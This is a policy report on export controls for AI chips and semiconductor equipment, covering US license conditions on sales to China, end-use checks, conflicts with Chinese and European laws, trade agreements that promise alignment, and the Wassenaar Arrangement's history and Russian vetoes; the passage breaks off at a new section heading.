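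The result changes when a company has more to lose in China. If the operator had a $250 million factory in Shanghai instead of a sales office, the penalties would be about equal, and it would have to judge which government was more likely to act. Nexperia's Chinese unit, whose factory and staff were in China, sided with its Chinese owner against its Dutch head office. Ignoring Chinese courts is also becoming more expensive. Morgan Lewis reports that a 2024 claim in Nanjing under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law was settled for 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million), nearly three times the assets of the operator's Shanghai subsidiary.

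## Who must cooperate under export control law?

Companies have enforceable duties to cooperate with export control authorities. Foreign governments mostly cooperate by choice, and no general rule of international law requires an ally to copy American controls on AI chips. Some laws, especially in China, forbid the cooperation that American rules require.

| Who cooperates | What they do | Legal force |
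|---|---|---|
| A company | Keeps export records for five years | Binding American law |
| A Chinese buyer of H200 chips | Screens its customers and names remote users | Condition of a license |
| A host government | Lets American officials inspect a site | Its own choice |
| A host government | Promises to protect the chips in its data centers | Usually a political commitment |
| An EU member state | Consults other members before some licensing decisions | Binding EU law |
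| Any UN member | Controls exports related to weapons of mass destruction | Binding UN resolution, but each state writes its own list |
| Malaysia | Aligns with American export controls | Clause in a signed agreement that is apparently not in force |

### What companies must do

The EAR require companies to keep records of exports and reexports for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. BIS can subpoena a company in Texas that refuses. A German distributor that reexports American goods has to keep similar records, but BIS cannot search its offices, so the agency relies mainly on the distributor's wish to keep buying American goods.

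The EAR impose no general duty to identify every final customer. Exporters ask anyway, because failing to ask is no defense. BIS can also make customer checks a condition of a particular license, as it did in January 2026 for sales of the H200 and comparable chips to China.

Suppose an American distributor wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires it to certify several things about the buyer and its customers:

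- The cloud company has described how it screens customers to keep out military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List, even if they would only use the chips remotely.
- The distributor has given BIS a list of the intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
- The cloud company and its customers will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a finished model) to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

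Nearly all of a Beijing cloud company's customers are in China, so the list of remote users would include most of them. The rule requires a list of intended users at the time of the application and sets no schedule for adding later ones, although BIS could set one in the license. BIS may not have intended it, but the condition on weights, read literally, would stop a customer from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese AI companies do.

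The independent laboratory that checks the chips before export may test a sample from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The test is a good safeguard against exporters understating a chip's performance, but it does not show who will use the chip.

A distributor may apply without these certifications, but BIS will then review the application under a presumption of denial. A license covers only the transaction described in the application, so a false certification or a sale on different terms violates the EAR.

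In May 2026, ICAS (2026), a Washington research institute, relayed a report that the Commerce Department had approved around 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent. Each could buy up to 75,000 H200 chips, enough to fill 9,375 eight-chip servers. American officials would need access to data centers in China to check what happens to the chips after delivery.

### Why inspectors need the host's permission

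BIS conducts end-use checks, which are visits to foreign companies to verify who they are and what they do with American goods. It does a pre-license check before deciding on an application and a post-shipment verification after delivery. Export control officers posted to American embassies carry out many of these checks. An officer may compare serial numbers with the shipping papers and ask staff what the equipment does.

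Under international law, a state cannot send officials to work in another state without that state's consent. Even a company that has accepted inspections as a condition of its license therefore cannot receive inspectors if its government objects. Host governments have no general duty to agree. In 2004, China and the United States agreed on procedures for these inspections, under which China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) arranges and joins them. BIS has no legal remedy under that understanding if the ministry delays.

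Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* mentions reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule end-use checks on time. On October 7, 2022, the day it announced its first chip controls on China, BIS responded with a policy that puts pressure on the companies to be checked instead.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy has two 60-day steps. If the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List. Exporters must then get a written statement from the company before shipping it anything subject to the EAR, even goods that need no license. If the government still does not cooperate, BIS begins a second 60-day process that can end with the company on the Entity List.

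BIS also changed the Entity List criteria to allow this. According to Paul Hastings' *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens*, the rule recognizes that a company can pose a risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control", such as a "sustained lack of cooperation by a host government authority".

BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List that day. For organizations already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* names Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large state-owned maker of memory chips, as one of the additions. BIS moved the company to the Entity List in December 2022 but also cited a risk that it would supply Huawei, so the case is a poor test of the policy.

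BIS's other decisions that month are better evidence. It removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after MOFCOM allowed checks, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia did not allow them. The threat seems to have worked on China, whose companies still had valuable American supplies to lose. It had little effect on Russia, which was at war and had already lost most of its supplies. Better relations may also explain part of China's change, since Presidents Biden and Xi had met in November.

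The policy is hard on an honest company, which can lose its suppliers because of a decision it did not make. BIS can reply that without a visit it cannot distinguish an honest company from a front. This is a good reason for extra paperwork and caution, but a weaker reason to put the company on the Entity List, since a missed visit is not evidence that the company diverted anything.

End-use checks are also less informative for cloud computing than for ordinary goods. An inspector can confirm that 9,375 servers are in the building, but can find out who used them last month only if the operator shares its customer records.

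### What assurances do host governments give?

BIS can approve a foreign company in advance as a "validated end user", which lets suppliers ship it specified items without a separate license for each sale. In October 2024 BIS opened this program to data centers. Applicants had to give details of their ownership, customers and security, and accept on-site reviews. BIS also planned to seek assurances from the host government about the security of the technology.

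The operator's promises become conditions of its authorization, which BIS can withdraw if the operator breaks them. The host government's assurances are usually political. If the government breaks them, the United States can stop approving chips for it but normally cannot enforce them in court.

BIS needs the host government's agreement as well as the operator's. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office warned that, under an earlier version of the program, the Commerce Department had approved companies in China before agreeing with the Chinese government on how American officials would visit them.

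The AI Diffusion Rule reshaped the data center program in January 2025, but the American government has continued to seek assurances in individual deals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Emirates had a strong reason to keep its promise because it wanted many more chips. A country that already has the chips it needs, or can buy them elsewhere, would lose less by breaking such a promise.

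### What allies owe each other

American law directs officials to seek cooperation from allies, but it cannot require allies to cooperate. In 50 USC 4811, part of the Export Control Reform Act, Congress declares that export controls are most effective when they are multilateral, and that unilateral controls are generally less effective on goods widely available abroad. This is a statement of policy, so a company cannot have a control struck down merely because no ally has joined it.

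50 USC 4817 sets a more specific duty for "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Once the government has identified such a technology, the Secretary of State must propose that the relevant multilateral regime control it too. If the regime has not done so after three years, American officials may decide whether to keep the unilateral control. Other countries can therefore ignore or reject the proposal, and the United States can continue the control alone. The section does not clearly cover AI chips, because BIS controls them for regional stability and not through this process.

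EU law requires member states to cooperate, but only with each other. Suppose a German company asks the German authorities for permission to send controlled servers from a Dutch warehouse to China. Under Article 14 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's main law on dual-use exports, Germany must consult the Netherlands. The Dutch normally have 10 working days to object, and an objection binds Germany.

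If, however, the servers are in Germany and the Netherlands has already refused an essentially identical sale, Article 16 requires Germany to consult the Dutch before approving the export. Germany can still approve it, as long as it explains its decision to the other members. The regulation also requires national authorities to exchange information and sets up a coordination group under the European Commission.

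Article 29 provides for dialogue with countries outside the EU "where appropriate". It encourages similar controls and the exchange of information, but does not require Germany to answer a question from BIS about a customer in Frankfurt.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, legally requires every UN member to maintain "appropriate effective" export and trans-shipment controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. A UN committee reviews states' progress but cannot punish them for weak controls.

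The argument that Resolution 1540 covers AI chips in general is weak. The resolution defines the materials it covers by reference to treaties, multilateral arrangements and national control lists, and does not make the American list binding on other countries. Supporters of the chip controls could make a fairly good argument that it covers a sale to a known weapons laboratory, since BIS says that AI can help design weapons of mass destruction.

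Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also share some information about exports, but under political commitments. None of these laws or arrangements requires an ally to adopt the American chip thresholds, turn away a Chinese cloud customer, tell BIS who rents chips on its territory, admit American inspectors or stop its companies from backfilling.

### Trade agreements that promise alignment

The United States has tried to create duties to cooperate through trade agreements. President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed one on October 26, 2025. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published by the American Presidency Project, requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls".

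Malaysia would do this "through its domestic regulatory process", so American rules would not automatically become Malaysian law. A softer clause asks Malaysia to cooperate, in line with its own law, with the aim of restricting dealings with companies on the US Entity List. In return, the United States "may" consider Malaysia's cooperation when it applies its own export controls.

The words "in force" could mean the controls that existed at signing or whatever controls exist at any given time. Under the first reading, the clause does not cover the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. The second fits the clause's purpose better, because a promise limited to the 2025 controls would soon be out of date. But it would also commit Malaysia to following rules it has not seen and let a foreign agency decide much of its export policy.

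The agreement has no tribunal. If one government thinks the other has broken the agreement, it should seek consultations when practicable and may then act under its own law. The United States could raise tariffs or grant fewer chip licenses. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide by a technology industry association, describes broadly similar enforcement clauses in all ten American agreements of this type.

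### Is the Malaysian agreement in force?

The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. It was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

The trade agreement's future had become doubtful on February 20, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers statute used to impose the American tariffs did not authorize them. Malaysia had made its concessions in return for a 19% tariff under that statute. According to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on March 16 and appeared to retreat the next day. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reports that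 neither government had issued a written termination notice. An American official told The Diplomat much the same (*Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal*, 2026).

Both governments still use the agreement to bargain over tariffs. In November the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, and was considering up to 25% if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari replied that total tariffs should not exceed the agreed 19% (Malaysiakini, *'You promised us 19pct'*, 2026).

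The agreement has therefore been signed and not terminated, but is apparently not in force. Fulcrum suggests that the agreement's security articles arguably survived the Supreme Court's ruling because they did not rest on the tariff statute. That may be right, but the articles bind no one until the agreement takes effect. Under customary treaty law, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose, but does not yet have to carry out its terms.

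Malaysia may align its controls for other reasons. In July 2025, three months before it signed, it began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The requirement does not cover renting the chips out.

### Taiwan and the countries that held out

Taiwan's agreement, signed in February 2026, could matter more for chips. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) explains that Taiwan would align its export controls with the American foreign direct product rule on semiconductors and equipment. If Taiwan did this through its own permits, the main jurisdictional objection to the American rule would be much weaker there, because Taiwan would be regulating exports from its own territory.

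Taiwan's cabinet also had to submit that agreement to the legislature for approval, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Kelley Drye's *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia* notes that Taiwan's agreement takes effect the day after the last notification that internal procedures are complete, whereas Indonesia's has a 90-day wait.

Other governments have resisted these terms. CSIS's *The Deal of the ART* attributes the lack of finished agreements with Vietnam and Thailand largely to difficulty agreeing on economic security provisions. Countries that did sign have so far gained little additional access to chips. Malaysia and Indonesia, which signed, are among the five countries for which BIS introduced a separate license requirement in November 2026. This weakens the American offer, since a government has less reason to adopt unpopular controls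 if its companies face the same licensing as those in Thailand, which has no finished agreement.

### Laws that forbid cooperation

Several countries restrict what people on their territory may do for foreign authorities. Switzerland's criminal code forbids anyone to perform official acts there for a foreign state without permission. An American officer who questioned a company in Zurich without Swiss consent could be committing a crime, as could anyone who helped.

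A 1968 French law forbids people to give economic, commercial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except through treaties and similar channels. An individual who breaks it can face six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if an international agreement supports it, though a company may have another legal ground for sending the data. Because these laws leave official channels open, they mostly slow cooperation between friendly governments rather than prevent it.

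China's restrictions are broader and more relevant to AI chips. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. In serious cases, authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its business license. A similar provision in the Personal Information Protection Law covers personal data.

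Article 32 of China's 2020 Export Control Law requires people and organizations in China to follow the law when they send information about export controls abroad, and bans them from sending it if doing so could endanger national security or interests. The article does not say how a company should judge whether information poses such a danger. A list of the companies that train AI models on a particular set of chips could plausibly fall under the ban.

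It is less clear how these laws apply when the Chinese buyer's data reaches BIS through a private company. The Beijing cloud company gives its list of remote users to the American distributor, which passes it to BIS. Article 36 refers to giving data to foreign agencies, so the cloud company could argue that it only answered a supplier's question. That argument is weak if the form states that the answers will go to BIS.

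### A check that one state requires and another forbids

Suppose the Beijing company gets its 10,000 H200s. Its American license requires it to accept post-shipment checks, and six months later an export control officer asks to visit and see the servers, their serial numbers and the records of who has used them.

If the company refuses, it breaks the terms under which it got the chips. If it lets the officer in without MOFCOM's consent, it bypasses the procedure the two governments agreed on. If it hands over the usage records without approval, it probably violates the Data Security Law, because the records are in China and the officer works for BIS's enforcement arm. It could face further penalties under Decree 835 if China had declared the American conditions improper.

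The company's best course is to ask MOFCOM to arrange the visit and to request separate approval for the records. MOFCOM could allow the officer to count servers but not to see customer data. BIS could then confirm that the chips were still in the building, but not that the company had kept military users out. It would have to decide whether this partial check was enough. If MOFCOM did not reply, BIS could add the company to the Unverified List after 60 days, even though the company had obeyed Chinese law and tried to obey American law.

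The conflict is smaller if the data center is in Singapore. An American officer needs Singapore's permission to visit, and Article 36 does not apply to records that the operator stores only in Singapore. But the operator also has to establish who owns its Beijing customer, and the documents that prove this are probably in China.

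## How do countries agree on controls through Wassenaar?

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list of goods to control, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, gave every member a veto over the others' sales. Since 2022 Russia has used Wassenaar's consensus rule to keep several advanced technologies off the list. Even without Russia's vetoes, the list would not cover rented computing power.

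### CoCom and the veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950. By the end of the Cold War it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods that they did not want the Soviet Union, its allies or China to have. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no inspectors.

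If the Dutch government wanted to let a company sell a listed computer to a research institute in Moscow in 1980, it had to ask the other members for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale. The veto prevented backfilling within the group, because a French company could not get permission for a sale the Dutch had refused unless the Dutch agreed. It did not bind companies in neutral countries such as Sweden, and it depended on exporters describing their goods honestly.

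### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold four machines for milling ship propellers to a Leningrad shipyard for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computer controls. The machines had nine axes of movement, and CoCom restricted machines that could coordinate more than two. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. The ministry licensed the sale, so the other CoCom members never had a chance to veto it.

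The scheme came to light because Kazuo Kumagai, who had been involved while working for the trading company that arranged the deal, wrote to CoCom's chairman in December 1985. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and reported no violation. American officials kept pressing with further evidence, and in 1987 the Norwegian and Japanese police confirmed the sale.

CoCom could not punish anyone, so national governments imposed the penalties, which were very uneven. A Tokyo court gave two employees suspended prison sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000. Japan also barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for such offenses from three years to five. The US Congress went much further in 1988. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company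 and barred the US government from buying from either parent company, with some exceptions.

American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. That claim is hard to establish because Soviet submarines were becoming quieter before the machines were in use. The Norwegian police found that companies elsewhere in Western Europe had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment since the 1970s. If the police were right, CoCom had missed violations for about a decade, even though the machines were enormous and stayed in one place.

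### What changed in 1996

CoCom's members closed it in March 1994 because the Soviet Union no longer existed and they wanted Russia to join a successor. György Molnár, who heads the Wassenaar secretariat, says in *General Debate Statement* (Molnár 2026) that 33 states founded the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. They named it after the Dutch town where they had negotiated it.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
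|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end of the Cold War | 42 |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Legal basis | Informal agreement | Informal agreement |
| Changing the lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Approving a sensitive export | Any member could veto it | The exporting state decides alone |

The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) makes each export decision the "sole responsibility" of the state concerned, but members must tell each other about certain exports and refusals. If Japan refuses to let a company sell a listed laser to a buyer in Vietnam, for example, it notifies the other members. Germany may still approve the same sale. If it does so within three years of Japan's refusal, it should tell the other members, preferably within 30 days of the approval and at most within 60.

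This exchange of information can embarrass a government that undercuts its partners, but it cannot stop the sale. It also covers only exports to countries outside the Arrangement. If a Taiwanese company ships AI servers to a data center in Japan, no government has to report it, because Taiwan is not a member and exports to members such as Japan are not covered. Russia also receives information about refusals, which gives other governments a reason to share less.

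### From the experts to national law

A proposed list entry goes first to the Experts Group, where technical specialists from the member governments negotiate its wording and thresholds. If they agree, the members can adopt it at the plenary, their annual meeting in Vienna. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, adding a technology can take up to three years.

One entry that members agreed on covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel on every side, which helps manufacturers make them smaller. The entry applies only to software specially designed for such chips, so it does not cover ordinary design tools.

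The members agreed to this entry in December 2021, but the agreement did not yet bind any company. In the United States, BIS published the entry on August 15, 2022, together with controls on three other technologies. According to the Federal Register, BIS implemented the rest of the December 2021 decisions in a rule that came out in February 2023. In the EU, the European Commission adds Wassenaar decisions to the common list of dual-use goods, and the Parliament and Council then have two months to object. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) dates the regulation for that round to October 21, 2022, and the regulation's publication to January 2023. A company selling the software from Germany therefore came under the new control months after BIS published its version.

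Some countries avoid this delay. Israel is not a member, but its export law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so new entries apply there immediately, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*.

Members can also take years to adopt controls they agreed to by consensus. In December 2013 they added surveillance tools to the control list, including software for breaking into computers. American security researchers objected that the wording would also restrict legitimate work, such as reporting flaws to foreign software makers, and the United States was unwilling to apply it. The members narrowed the entries in 2017, but the United States did not issue its rule until 2021.

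### Measuring a computer

CoCom already controlled computers by speed, although the United States and Japan also had a separate arrangement for supercomputers. Wassenaar now uses a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines it as an adjusted peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The calculation is:

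APP = the sum, over all processors, of W × R

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, a type once common in supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. The result is measured in weighted teraflops.

When the United States adopted this measure in 2006, the limit for a computer was 0.75 weighted teraflops. By 2018 it was 29, and in December 2021 the members raised it to 70, more than 90 times the original limit. They kept raising it because ordinary servers kept reaching it, and controlling widely available servers creates a lot of paperwork for exporters without keeping the machines from anyone.

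AI chips expose a different problem, which a higher limit cannot fix. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so for a server with eight of them, ignoring its ordinary processors:

8 × 67 × 0.3 = 160.8 weighted teraflops

That is well over the limit. Nvidia's newer B300 is much faster at AI work, with more than three times the H100's TPP, but Nvidia gave it very little 64-bit capacity. Eight B300s together perform about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second:

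10 × 0.3 = 3 weighted teraflops

The newer server is about one-fiftieth as powerful as the older one by Wassenaar's measure, APP. APP made sense when the main concern was simulating nuclear explosions or aircraft, which requires precise arithmetic. Modern AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP does not count, so TPP is a much better measure for AI chips.

### Why the list does not cover renting

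Wassenaar divides each category of its dual-use list into the same five sections, labeled A to E: equipment and components, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. "Technology" here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a factory's production instructions.

A Beijing company that rents H100s in Japan receives only the results of its own calculations, not an item from any of these sections. Those results might be controlled if, for example, they were the design of a listed weapon component, but a typical AI model is not on the list.

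The members could agree to add services, since nothing in the Arrangement's form prevents it. EU law already regulates two services related to dual-use goods, brokering and technical assistance. But the present entries describe items by their technical properties, and a control on renting computing power would need a different kind of entry. Whether a rental is sensitive depends on who the customer is, how much computing power it uses and for how long. The members would have to agree on these criteria and on which customers are a concern, in an organization that names no target country.

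### What Russia has blocked

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two months after the members had agreed on controls for the chip design software. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia has since vetoed additions to the control lists of Wassenaar and two other export control regimes. Several major additions to the Wassenaar list have failed. The members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which some governments and the EU later adopted on their own. The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behavior for how few changes the regimes made to their lists in 2024.

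The Latvian government's *Technical Proposals* contains draft entries for many of these technologies. One covers the technology for producing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The members had already agreed in 2021 to control the software for designing these chips. Other entries cover lithography machines, equipment for depositing and etching thin layers, and quantum computers with at least 34 working qubits (their basic units) and low enough error rates.

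The document does not mention Russia, but its drafts match the subjects of a joint declaration by EU members, which the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) describes as covering AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies. The EU told the other Wassenaar members about the declaration in May 2025. The drafts are therefore likely to be mostly the entries Russia would not accept.

The draft entry for AI chips uses the same TPP formula as the American rule but sets the threshold at 6,000 instead of 4,800. A data-center chip with a TPP of 5,400 would fall within the American entry but not this one, while an H100 is far above both. The drafters apparently started from the American text. They explain that a chip can reach 6,000 in either of two ways:

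750 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 6,000

300 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 4,800

The second example is wrong for the new threshold but correct for the American one. The draft still shows that governments had worked out a common technical definition of a controlled AI chip. A similarly worded entry in the EU's own list took effect in November 2026.

### Russia's reasons

Russia's stated reasons are hard to establish because the members negotiate in private. According to CSIS, Russia wants to keep its international status, ensure the Arrangement "is not directed against it" and veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

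These motives are plausible but second-hand. Russia also has a practical reason to block new entries. Western governments already restrict exports of advanced technology to Russia, so a new entry would change little in their trade with Russia. But countries that copy the list, including some that have not joined the Western sanctions, might begin to require licenses for goods that Russia still buys from them.

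### Keeping new members out

New members also need the consent of every existing member. Montenegro began its application about ten years ago and says it has met all the formal conditions. According to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), Montenegro accuses Russia in a government document of having obstructed new admissions "for some time". The Russian embassy did not answer a journalist's questions about this. Relations between the two countries have been poor since before Montenegro joined NATO in 2017.

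The European Commission reports that one participating state, which it does not name, is also blocking Albania's admission. Russia is not the only member to use the rule this way. Turkey has long opposed admitting Cyprus, the only EU country outside the Arrangement.

Exclusion makes little difference to Montenegro's export controls, because its laws already refer to the Wassenaar lists. Montenegro mainly loses a vote and access to the other members' notices. It has also promised to join as part of its bid for EU membership, and it cannot keep that promise while Russia vetoes its admission.

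### The 2025 plenary

The consensus rule has not stopped all work. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the members met in Vienna on December 3 and 4, 2025. They updated or clarified entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance. They "reviewed the progress" of membership applications, and the number of participating states stayed at 42.

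The statement lists no new control on AI chips or quantum computers. The changes it lists are useful maintenance and show that Russia still agrees to some updates. They took almost a year to reach European exporters, because the next EU list took effect on November 20, 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The members scheduled another plenary for December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year, with South Korea as chair.

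### Replace it or keep it?

The case for replacing the Arrangement starts with Russia, which the other members cannot remove. CSIS points out that the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure, so removing Russia would require a unanimous decision, and Russia would vote against it. While Russia remains a member, the list falls behind in the technologies governments most want to control. Some industry groups are also frustrated. VDMA, which represents German and other European machine builders, wants governments to adopt the proposals they have discussed regardless of Russian vetoes. Two Swedish industry associations have called for a separate EU regime.

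A new regime would require governments to rewrite the many national laws that refer to the Wassenaar lists. CSIS reports that European governments are wary of a group that openly targets China. The founders could agree faster if they left out every country likely to object, but they would lose members such as India and Turkey.

SIPRI defends the existing regimes, arguing that they have kept functioning and that proposals to replace them have attracted little support, which it takes as evidence of their "unique role". The lack of support is weaker evidence than it appears, since governments may have failed to build an alternative because it is difficult, or because the United States has lost interest in working with others. SIPRI itself notes reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

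SIPRI argues more convincingly that the discussions are useful even when a veto prevents a decision, and the Latvian drafts support this. Governments that have worked on the same text are more likely to control the same goods when they later act separately, so a company selling in ten countries has fewer definitions to learn. But this benefit comes from technical meetings, which a smaller group could hold without Russia.

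The shared list would be harder to replace. CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the countries outside the Arrangement that have adopted similar controls. Even Hong Kong, which is part of China, uses the APP measure in its controls on computer software, and its Trade and Industry Department records six amendments to that entry since 2009. Molnár calls the lists a "public good" and says the secretariat holds regular talks with 45 partner countries. Some of these governments would probably find it harder to copy a list written by an openly anti-Chinese coalition. SIPRI argues that controls lose legitimacy when they target particular states instead of applying to everyone.

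Wide adoption matters for AI computing power because many countries can host data centers. None of the five countries with their own license requirement for American chips, including Malaysia and Singapore, belongs to Wassenaar. They could copy a Wassenaar entry for AI chips if there were one, but each would still decide which buyers to supply.

SIPRI also suggests reviewing China's stalled applications to join Wassenaar and two other regimes, in the hope that China would bring its controls closer to international standards. Admitting China might help control goods that all the members want to keep from terrorists or weapons programs. But it would make an agreement on AI chips even less likely, because China could veto controls that the United States designed to limit China's access to those chips.

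The strongest case is therefore for keeping Wassenaar for the goods its members still agree on and leaving AI chips to smaller groups. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that governments are increasingly doing this, and that during 2025 they created more controls outside the regimes but made no serious attempt to dismantle the regimes.

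## How do groups of allies match controls without a wider agreement?

Small groups of allies match controls by writing similar rules into their own laws, usually after private bargaining. The United States encourages this by exempting countries that adopt equivalent controls and threatening to apply American law to those that do not. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of many chipmaking machines, but they do not appear to have adopted the servicing ban that American lawmakers want.

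### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Suppose only countries A and B make a machine that Chinese chipmakers need, and each earns $2 billion a year from selling it to China. If both stop selling, China can't get the machine, and each country gains security it values at $3 billion. If only one stops, the other takes over its sales and earns the full $4 billion, but neither gains any security because China still gets its machines.

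The table gives A's gain and then B's, in billions of dollars:

| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A sells | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint restriction to both selling, but each does better by selling, whatever the other does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B restricts, and 2 instead of 0 if B sells. The same is true for B, so both sell.

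Countries can sometimes escape the dilemma if they deal with each other year after year. If B starts selling and A does the same the following year, B gains $1 billion in the first year and loses $1 billion in every later one. B may therefore keep its promise, as long as A would notice a breach. Governments mostly keep their license decisions secret, which makes breaches harder to notice.

### Penalties, payments and exemptions

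A penalty can change B's choice. If A can make B lose $1.5 billion for backfilling, perhaps by withholding parts, selling is worth only $2.5 billion to B, while restricting is worth $3 billion. Any penalty above $1 billion is enough, and A never has to impose it if B believes the threat.

A could instead pay B $1.5 billion to restrict, which makes restricting worth $4.5 billion to B. But this would leave A with only $1.5 billion of its own gain, less than it earns when both countries sell. The payment makes sense only if A values the security more. If A values it at $5 billion, for example, it still has $3.5 billion after paying. A could also offer B lower tariffs or better access to chips instead of money.

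Country A can combine an extraterritorial rule with an exemption. It declares that its law covers country B's machines and that it will refuse licenses to export them to China, but it exempts B if B adopts its own control. If A can enforce the rule, B loses the sales either way, so B will prefer its own control because its own officials decide on licenses and its companies answer to one government instead of two.

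This fails if A's rule is easy to ignore. Suppose the rule stops only a fifth of B's sales and costs B $0.5 billion in legal trouble. B still earns $3.2 billion and gets a fifth of the security benefit:

3.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = $3.3 billion

That is more than the $3 billion B gets by restricting, so B keeps selling. B is harder to persuade if it worries less about China and values the security at only $1 billion, because the penalty then has to exceed $3 billion to make it stop selling.

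### The 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted alone in restricting supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell to those factories. In January 2023, the three governments reached an unpublished understanding, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls that summer.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
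|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Main equipment | Listed machines for making advanced chips | 23 types, including machines for cleaning, etching and lithography | Advanced lithography machines and some deposition machines |
| Destinations | Mainly China | All, with easier licensing for 42 friendly countries and regions | All outside the EU |
| Broad control on unlisted goods for advanced Chinese factories | Yes | No | No |
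| Limits on what citizens may do at those factories | Yes | No | No |

The governments matched their equipment lists much more closely than their rules on selling to Chinese factories. Suppose an advanced chip factory in Shanghai wants a cleaning machine that is too ordinary to appear on any list. An American supplier needs a license because of what the factory makes, but a Japanese supplier can generally sell the machine without one.

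Japan and the Netherlands also avoided naming China as the target of their rules. Because the other large buyers were friendly countries, these rules covered mostly the same trade as a control aimed at China would have, but they gave Beijing less of a pretext to retaliate.

### How the Dutch took over an American control

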